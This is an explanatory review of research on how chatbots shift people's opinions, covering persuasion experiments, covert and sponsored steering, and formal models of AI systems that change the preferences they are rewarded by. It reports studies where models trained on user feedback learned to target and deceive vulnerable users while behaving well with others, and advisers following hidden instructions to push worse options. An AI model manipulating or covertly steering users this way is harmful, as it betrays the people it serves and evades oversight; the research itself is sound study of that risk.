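*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a chatbot's influence on opinions by comparing it with the influence of a deliberative poll. This comparison doesn't require deciding which opinions are right. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind.

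The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had held between 2019 and 2023. Some proposals dealt with taxes, benefits, energy or voting, and the rest came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic they had rated, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The control group was important because half of the topics concerned chatbots, and using one for any purpose might change people's opinions about them.

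Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. In the policy discussions, the models' only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, and the researchers encouraged participants to use the chatbot to explore their own views.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one this strong about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for those about chatbots. The travel group showed no such relationship. Hewitt and colleagues also found the pattern when they looked separately at each party's supporters and at people with different starting opinions.

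A correlation of this kind can be high even when the polls and the conversations shift opinion on some proposals in opposite directions. Suppose support for three proposals changed by +1, 0 and -1 in the polls, and by +1.5, +1 and +0.5 in the conversations. The correlation would be perfect, even though the third proposal lost support in the polls and gained it in the conversations.

People's opinions moved closer together in the polls but not in the conversations. The standard deviation, which measures how far apart people's ratings are, fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 in the conversations about political proposals and by 0.10 in those about chatbots. These increases fell just short of differing significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the policy discussions may not have caused them. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed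 by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed in the conversations (+0.03).

Two groups can shift equally far on average even though opinions converge in one and diverge in the other. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. If their final ratings are 4, 5, 7 and 8, the average rises to 6 and they are closer together. Final ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 9 also average 6, but leave them further apart.

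Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not confirm, that the conversations didn't bring people together because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Another possible reason is that members of a discussion group all hear the same arguments, including ones they would not have asked for, while a chatbot user decides what to ask. Researchers could check both explanations by comparing the arguments the chatbots gave to supporters and opponents of the same proposal.

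The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated them quite differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A developer who collected only these ratings would have learned little about how each model influenced people.

### Why a matching shift is not enough

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling people. A chatbot might produce the same shift by accurately explaining what companies do with the data, or by inventing a story about a leak. DeliberationBench compares only the ratings before and after a conversation, so it would give both conversations the same score. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the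 "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

People may also respond differently to a chatbot than to other members of a group. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in arguing. Other research has found that people were persuaded about as much whichever partner they thought they had, so this difference may not be general. If it is, people who learn about a proposal from a chatbot will question the arguments they hear less than they would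 in a discussion group.

For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to score well on their benchmark. Training would reward any technique that moved opinions by the right amount, much as immediate ratings rewarded false claims in the simulated shop. It could also penalize a chatbot for supplying an important fact that the briefing had left out, since that fact might give people good reason to move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants.

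The polls are also an imperfect target. Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. Facts also change, and the researchers left out immigration because its polling data were out of date. Most opinions in the 2023 forum didn't move detectably more than the control group's, so a model that learned to reproduce all the shifts would partly learn random variation.

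The researchers instead recommend using the benchmark as a warning sign. They would worry about a model whose effects were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those of the polls, especially if the differences benefited the company that made it. They also want separate tests of whether a model leads people to believe true information and represents different viewpoints fairly.

### What chatbots can do when told to persuade

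The shifts in DeliberationBench were smaller than in experiments where the model was told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each shift against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

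| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, even though the debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn a bonus of up to £1,000. Coaching also let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

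The AI's main advantage was probably the amount of information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

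The AI influenced behavior as well as survey answers, although the stakes were low. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The choice of model may matter more when the model is trying to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

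A chatbot can have a large effect on people's opinions without being told to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. One version had no instruction to persuade but could still give relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced belief by an average of 11.6 points, which was not detectably different from the effect of the version told to persuade. Only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. A chatbot that neutrally explains the consequences of a proposal could therefore shift opinions substantially if the facts it gives mostly favor one side.

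### Covert persuasion and openness about the aim

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion by chatbots. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

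Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Being open about an attempt to persuade therefore doesn't guarantee that its influence will be small.

However, the experiment doesn't show that openness makes persuasion stronger. The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, while the open conversation allowed direct argument about it. That difference in exposure could explain the whole result.

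Other researchers have varied openness while keeping the chatbot the same. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and randomly varied what they learned about it beforehand:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
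| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no real difference on its own, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to one. Learning the chatbot's goal halved its effect, and people who knew the goal reported arguing back more. But the chatbot still shifted their opinions by six points after they had read its instructions, which included an order to hide that goal.

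A more general warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This reduced the change in their opinions by 48%. In the second of two experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant further difference.

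A smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily better. A warning may help people notice missing arguments, but it may also lead them to dismiss accurate evidence. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find ways to reduce manipulation without losing the benefits of accurate AI. Neither experiment can show whether the people who changed their minds less had better reasons for their final opinions.

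Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. But a developer that collects preferences can pay people to sit through an explanation and answer right afterwards, much like a survey experiment. If the explanation argued for one side, the 21-point shift would be a better guide to its effect than the 1-point shift.

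Covert influence can also be large when people ask for advice about the choice being influenced. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a book from a large catalog without telling them that a fifth of the products were sponsored. When an AI agent tried to persuade them, the share who chose a sponsored book nearly tripled.

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet at least three-quarters of users called the advisers helpful. As in the shopping study, ratings given straight after the advice would not have revealed the problem.

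### Accuracy, persistence and later endorsement

Most of these experiments measure the opinion that people state just after a conversation, which could change because of true or false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

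In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbot argued either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. Both versions substantially changed people's beliefs, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. People rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative.

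The developer's choices made a large difference, though. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. An accuracy rule would be a sensible minimum for a chatbot that explains consequences, but the chatbot could still present only the true facts that favor one side.

The shifts also fade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on opinions about immigration remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations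 had disappeared when people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

A developer who stored people's answers on the day would therefore have a record of opinions that had mostly faded within a year. The fading doesn't prove the original change was a mistake, because people can forget good reasons as easily as bad ones. Reminding them of the facts before asking again would help show whether they had forgotten the reasons or rejected them.

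People's confidence in their views can also change while their average rating stays the same. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations in which a chatbot tried to weaken or strengthen people's views reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, with no evidence of strengthening. Someone who gives the same rating with less confidence may be easier to persuade next time, or may better understand how difficult the question is.

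People may hold a lasting opinion that they would not endorse if they learned how it came about. DeliberationBench asked people whether the chatbot had changed their views, and about 44% said it had, but that doesn't show whether they were glad of the change. Costello and colleagues came closer to testing endorsement by correcting the false claims after the conversation. The corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs, so people generally did not keep opinions that depended on falsehoods once they knew. Researchers could extend this test to policy questions by showing participants the chatbot's instructions, a fact-check of its claims and the main arguments it left out, and then asking for their opinion again. A control group would show how much of any reversal was just the original effect wearing off.

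## Formal models of AI systems that can change the preferences they serve

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments changed opinions because researchers told them to, or as a side effect of discussing a topic. Training can also produce a system that changes people because they then give it better ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer checking average behavior could easily miss the problem.

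Developers usually treat ratings as measurements of a fixed preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption and ask what an AI system should maximize if its actions can change what the person wants. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might have caused this change by soothing her worries about her health. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

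### From a fixed reward to a changing one

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a system that makes a series of decisions. It has four parts:

- the states the world can be in
- the actions the system can take
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward function, which gives each step a score

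A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy $\pi$ is the one with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $H$ is the horizon, or the number of steps that count.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, to a Markov decision process and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. This state includes anything about the person that affects how they evaluate a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

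With several reward functions, "the highest total reward" no longer has a single meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at -100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score being left alone at -100 and being shown the theories at 100. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which the researchers call normative ambiguity. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the world's state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the developer still has to choose which set of scores to use.

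### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which settles that question differently.

**Real-time reward** scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to this. Showing Bob conspiracy theories for three steps gives a total reward of -100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 30, so the system maximizes reward by converting him. The researchers prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions, where the person can't return to the first after changing. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

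**Final reward** scores everything by the preferences the person ends up with. This has some appeal, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it gives the system even more freedom to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles standard RLHF for language models, in which annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins them over by flattery or by hiding information still gets the higher score.

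**Initial reward** scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. A developer does something similar by training a reward model once and optimizing a system against it for a long time. The system is not directly rewarded for making the person easier to please, but it can lock in those initial preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns its rewards from a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns when the client would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining may not help, because the client will express the same preferences that the system has preserved.

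Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimizes for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The other five objectives try to avoid these problems:

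- **Natural shifts reward** uses the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the AI system.
- **Constrained real-time reward** uses the person's preferences at each moment, but allows only policies that let those preferences develop as they would have without the system.
- **Myopic reward** counts only the next step. This rules out slow campaigns of influence but not clickbait, which pays off immediately and costs the user's trust later.
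- **Privileged reward** uses one set of preferences that the designer considers correct.
- **ParetoUD** allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved by one reward function without doing worse by another.

### One change of taste under eight objectives

Suppose a listener likes folk music, and a streaming service can play either folk or techno. A week of folk is worth 5 to the folk fan. A week of techno is worth 2 to the folk fan, but 9 to the techno fan that the listener would become after one week of it. Suppose also that a techno fan would value a week of folk at 3, and that without the service the listener would keep playing folk. Over four weeks, the objectives give these totals:

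| Objective | Four weeks of folk | Four weeks of techno | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 20 | 8 | Folk |
| Final reward | 20 | 36 | Techno |
| Real-time reward | 20 | 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 29 | Techno |
| Natural shifts reward | 20 | 8 | Folk |
| Constrained real-time reward | 20 | Not allowed | Folk |
| Myopic reward (first week only) | 5 | 2 | Folk |
| Privileged reward, folk fan's taste | 20 | 8 | Folk |
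| Privileged reward, techno fan's taste | 12 | 36 | Techno |
| ParetoUD | Allowed | Not allowed, since the folk fan scores it 8 instead of 20 | Folk |

Under real-time reward, the better choice depends on the horizon. Folk scores higher over one week, 5 to 2, but techno scores higher over two weeks, 11 to 10. Under initial reward, the better choice depends on the starting date. If the service had first collected ratings when the listener was a techno fan, techno would score higher, 36 to 12, and the service would keep playing it even if the listener began to drift back to folk.

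Final and real-time reward also require comparing scores given under two different tastes. A 9 from the techno fan beats a 5 from the folk fan only if both use the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Bob could express his dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist by scoring it far below -100, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Initial reward avoids this difficulty because it compares 5 with 2, both given by the same person at the same time.

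### An accurate display with the same numbers

Suppose someone keeps all their retirement savings in a bank account because they wrongly believe that shares usually lose money over 30 years. They value the account at 5 and shares at 2. An assistant could show them an accurate graph of long-term returns. They would then buy shares, and would value shares at 9 and the account at 3.

This example uses the same numbers as the listener example, so each objective leads to the same choice. Initial reward protected the listener from a change of taste, but here it leads the assistant to withhold the graph, because the uninformed saver scores the result at 2. Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD also lead the assistant to withhold it.

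Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob. An objective that uses only the mathematical structure of the two cases has to treat them alike.

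The objectives that allow influence don't reliably favor the truth either. The person in the earlier example valued a risky option at 8.5, and preferred it to a safe one worth 5, because they underestimated how often it failed. If they rate the assistant before the outcome, final reward favors hiding the real failure rate, because 8.5 is higher than 5. If they rate it after seeing the outcome, as in hindsight simulation, the risky option averages only 1, so final reward favors showing the failure rate. Hindsight ratings would not protect the listener who became a techno fan, though, because they would still rate the change a 9 afterward.

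The obvious repair is to treat beliefs separately from preferences. Carroll and colleagues think a change in beliefs should generally not count as a change in the reward function, and suggest that a developer could score each step as the person would with correct beliefs. The assistant would then show the saver the graph, because the saver, if informed, would score shares 9 and the bank account 3. The service would still keep playing folk, because the folk fan has made no factual mistake.

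However, someone has to decide which beliefs are correct, and ratings mix beliefs with preferences. Current reward-learning methods also pick up passing moods, temptations and biases. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method will recover a person's "true reward function," if there is one.

### How far the result reaches

According to the paper's abstract, all eight objectives "either err towards causing undesirable AI influence, or are overly risk-averse." In the paper's examples, six of them can lead to undesirable influence. The other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, often allow the system to do nothing at all.

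The researchers tested eight objectives on small invented cases, and one bad case is enough to count against an objective. This is weaker than a proof that every possible objective must fail. They also decided for themselves which outcomes were undesirable, and say that readers may disagree. The comparison of Bob and Diana applies more broadly, to any objective that uses only the numbers, including ones nobody has proposed yet. A developer could avoid this problem by recording more about how each change came about.

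Real systems are harder than the examples in other respects. The researchers assume that the developer knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it. They also assume that the system has the option of doing nothing, which gives them a baseline for measuring influence. But a social media feed has to show something, and any selection of posts will influence the reader somewhat.

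### Assistants that keep learning

Developers might hope to prevent lock-in by continually updating the assistant's record of what the user wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this with a mathematical model at Google DeepMind. Simulated users hold values that suit their circumstances more or less well, and the circumstances keep changing. At each step, three things happen:

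- The assistant's record moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values.
- The user's values move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the assistant's record, because the user relies on the assistant.
- The user's values also move a fraction $w$ of the way towards the values that suit the circumstances.

For a single user and a steady rate of change, the user ends up behind the circumstances by

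$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w} \text{ steps.}$$

With the paper's default settings of $\lambda$ = 0.1 and $w$ = 0.05, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence ($\alpha$ = 0) is 20 steps behind. The lag is 40 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 100 steps when it is 0.4. Faster updating shortens the lag. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 cuts it from 100 steps to 36.

The user may not notice the problem. The gap between the user and the assistant's record is $1/\lambda$, or 10 steps with the default settings, no matter how strongly the assistant influences the user. To the user, an assistant that causes a lag of 100 steps seems to match their values as well as one that causes a lag of 40. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

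The model contains no data from real users, and it assumes that people should move towards the values that suit the circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might do some good. The researchers propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user's values fall far behind the circumstances, but a developer would first have to know which values the user ought to hold.

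### Serving informed preferences

Another reply is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an early method for inferring them. Its algorithm checks whether a false belief or a strong temptation could explain a surprising choice, instead of treating the choice as random error. It estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from a sequence of actions in a simple grid world, and reached the same kinds of conclusions as human judges. But a few actions often fit several explanations.

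Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. An assistant that served them would show the saver the graph, and the idea could extend to what people would want after thinking harder about their values. But informed preferences don't settle cases in which those preferences themselves change. People drift into new tastes, practice an art to learn to appreciate it, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

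An assistant could give some weight to both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that people should combine the values of their past, present and future selves. If the listener's new taste gets weight $q$ and the old one gets $1-q$, a week of each kind of music is worth

$$\text{techno: } 2(1-q) + 9q = 2 + 7q, \qquad \text{folk: } 5(1-q) + 3q = 5 - 2q.$$

Techno scores higher under the formula if $q$ is more than one third. Whether to change the listener therefore depends on $q$, and neither taste provides an impartial basis for setting its value.

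Keswani and colleagues face the same choice with the people whose decisions about kidney patients kept shifting for unknown reasons. If these people are still forming their preferences, a developer should wait and keep asking. If they prefer to weigh each case from scratch, the developer could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

### Agreeing on norms for the assistant's role

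Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target. They point out that RLHF annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for a good assistant, rather than report what they want for themselves. Developers could therefore aim for those standards directly and use preferences as evidence about them. In this account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also lets the person's values grow without manipulating or restricting them.

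The people affected by a system would negotiate its norms, which could differ from system to system. Negotiation can protect interests that a simple vote would override. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favor the chatbot, but a negotiated rule could give the copyright holders a veto.

Norms can also depend on how a preference changed, which the numbers in the worked example don't capture. One such norm is that an assistant should present relevant facts accurately but not try to change people's tastes without their agreement. Under this rule, the assistant would show the saver the graph and leave the listener's taste for folk alone. *Who's in Charge?* used a similar rule to classify real conversations. It didn't count a change of values as a distortion if the change followed naturally from correcting a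 factual misunderstanding, or if the user had thoughtfully adopted the AI's perspective and felt that the new view was authentically theirs. The second exception is riskier, because Bob, once converted, might also feel that his new preferences were authentically his.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant allows "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, but leave society to decide which these are. Where people can't agree, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, or letting each group run its own system if others are hardly affected. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system can seriously harm outsiders.

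Norms may be easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome, but developers still have to find out what people would accept. If developers ask them, the answers will depend on the wording, the briefing and what people have seen of the consequences. If developers instead predict a hypothetical agreement, they have to make assumptions about how much the parties know and how they would bargain.

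### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems inevitably influence preferences, and that developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They object that ParetoUD always permits doing nothing, and would probably recommend it in most real situations. Their model represents beliefs and preferences separately. It also distinguishes what the AI does from how the interface presents it, since designers control the interface and may cause some of the influence themselves.

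The system would try to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should not regret the course of events when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it shouldn't move preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
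- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

This framework separates beliefs from preferences, so it can treat the saver and the listener differently. The graph reduces the saver's factual error, which satisfies epistemic integrity, and leaves the underlying wish for a comfortable retirement unchanged. A week of techno changes the listener's taste itself, which the bounded influence constraint could forbid. After becoming a techno fan, the listener would endorse the change, so reflective endorsement alone would offer little protection.

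The constraints permit the assistant to show the graph but don't require it. Its choice depends on its estimate of the saver's well-being, which it has to infer from what people do and say. If it relied on the uninformed saver's ratings, it still wouldn't show the graph. Epistemic integrity also doesn't cover a display that makes one true fact more prominent without changing any belief. Only bounded influence might restrict such a display, and it would restrict a useful lesson in the same way.

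Another difficulty is that Kanwal and Tran's measure of influence counts most heavily against lasting changes, because it adds up the distance between the person's actual preferences and the baseline at every step. If an assistant shifts someone's taste by 0.1 and the shift lasts, it uses up a budget of 1 after ten steps, while a shift of 0.5 that disappears after one step uses only half of it. Lasting changes, such as learning to enjoy reading, may be the ones people value most.

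Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and haven't tested it on people. They leave open how to measure preferences and factual error, how much change to allow, and which baseline to use. They suggest that an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's instead of with no teaching. They also accept that the course an addicted person's preferences would take without intervention may be harmful, so staying close to it would protect the addiction.

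## Criteria for telling reflection from steering

A developer who wants an assistant to influence people only in acceptable ways has to distinguish reflection from steering. Reflection is a change of judgment that comes from accurate information or from reasons the person accepts. Steering is a change produced by selection, emphasis or falsehood that serves a result someone else has chosen. The definitions overlap because someone else can select accurate information to get the result they want.

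### A simulation that shows half of the harm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take a common painkiller with their other medicine. The chatbot can answer, or it can refuse and tell them to see a doctor. Suppose that if it answers, 10 of every 1,000 people who ask come to serious harm, because they misread the answer or leave out an important fact about their health. If it refuses, 30 of every 1,000 come to equally serious harm, because some people guess. A rater who knew these figures and cared only about preventing harm would want the chatbot to answer.

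The developer instead shows raters a simulation of one of the 10 people harmed by an answer and doesn't simulate a refusal. The simulation is accurate, but a rater who had favored answering now favors refusing.

The rater's beliefs or attention could explain the switch. The rater may assume that refusals harm nobody, and so compare 10 harms with none. Or the rater may know both figures but give the kind of harm shown in the simulation $k$ times as much weight as the other kind. Answering then counts as $-10k$ and refusing as $-30$, so the rater prefers refusing when $k$ is more than 3.

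The developer could also have shown only one of the 30 people harmed by a refusal. A rater who had favored refusing might then switch to answering. This display is just as one-sided, but it leads to the choice an informed rater would make.

### What a fully informed person would want

People often have a fact wrong and so want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Full-information theories therefore define what is good for people as what they would want if they knew enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind.

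Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how philosophers arrived at the most developed version by answering counterexamples:

1. Something is good for a person if they want it. This fails for someone who wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects.
2. It is good for them if they would want it after learning about it and its effects. But they may not understand what they learn, and facts about a movie don't tell them how watching it would affect them.
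3. It is good for them if they would want it after experiencing every life open to them, with the ability to understand it all and no mistakes in reasoning about how to reach their goals. But this ideal self may be too different from the actual person. A laborer's ideal self may love proving theorems, which doesn't make a hard theorem good for the laborer.
4. It is good for them if their ideal self, considering their actual situation, would want them to want it.

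The last version comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). According to the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), it is designed to avoid the mistake of assuming that what suits the ideal self also suits the actual one. For example, an ideal self who knows everything doesn't need a doctor's opinion, but would want the actual person to get one.

By this criterion, the rater who switched to refusing made a mistake and the rater who switched to answering did not. It makes no difference that the displays were one-sided, because the criterion applies to the final judgment, not to how the rater reached it.

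*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) calls the approach "unworkable," and Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion. Both argue that no single viewpoint can hold all the experiences the ideal self needs, because some viewpoints exclude others. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, contrasts comparing lives with comparing ice cream flavors. Someone can try licorice and then peach without becoming a different person, but appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a very different character from appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. Somebody who could take on both characters might have none of their own from which to prefer either life.

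Living the lives one after another doesn't help, because the order matters. If the ideal self remembers the earlier lives, something that shocked her in the first will no longer shock her by the tenth, so she won't experience the tenth as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences them accurately but still has to compare them afterwards, and it is unclear whose standards she should use. Order also mattered, on a smaller scale, in the anchoring experiments, where people who had considered the same three numbers in opposite orders ended up asking for different payments.

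Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that an all-knowing adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that a more modest theory avoids the objection by asking what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Raters can usually manage with less. For the painkiller question, they mostly need two numbers and some idea of what each harm involves. The objection is more serious for questions such as whether chatbots should offer lifelong companionship, where the consequences include changes in the person who judges them.

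The ideal self's motives are also a problem. Shemmer imagines an ideal self who converts to a religion that the facts permit but don't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. Stipulating that the ideal self is benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A developer who tries to predict what informed raters would want has a similar problem, because some of the predicted changes in preference may go beyond what the information supports.

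### Experiences that change the person who judges

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks readers to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. All their friends have already done it and love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. Readers can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and their friends' advice is suspect because the friends now have the preferences of vampires.

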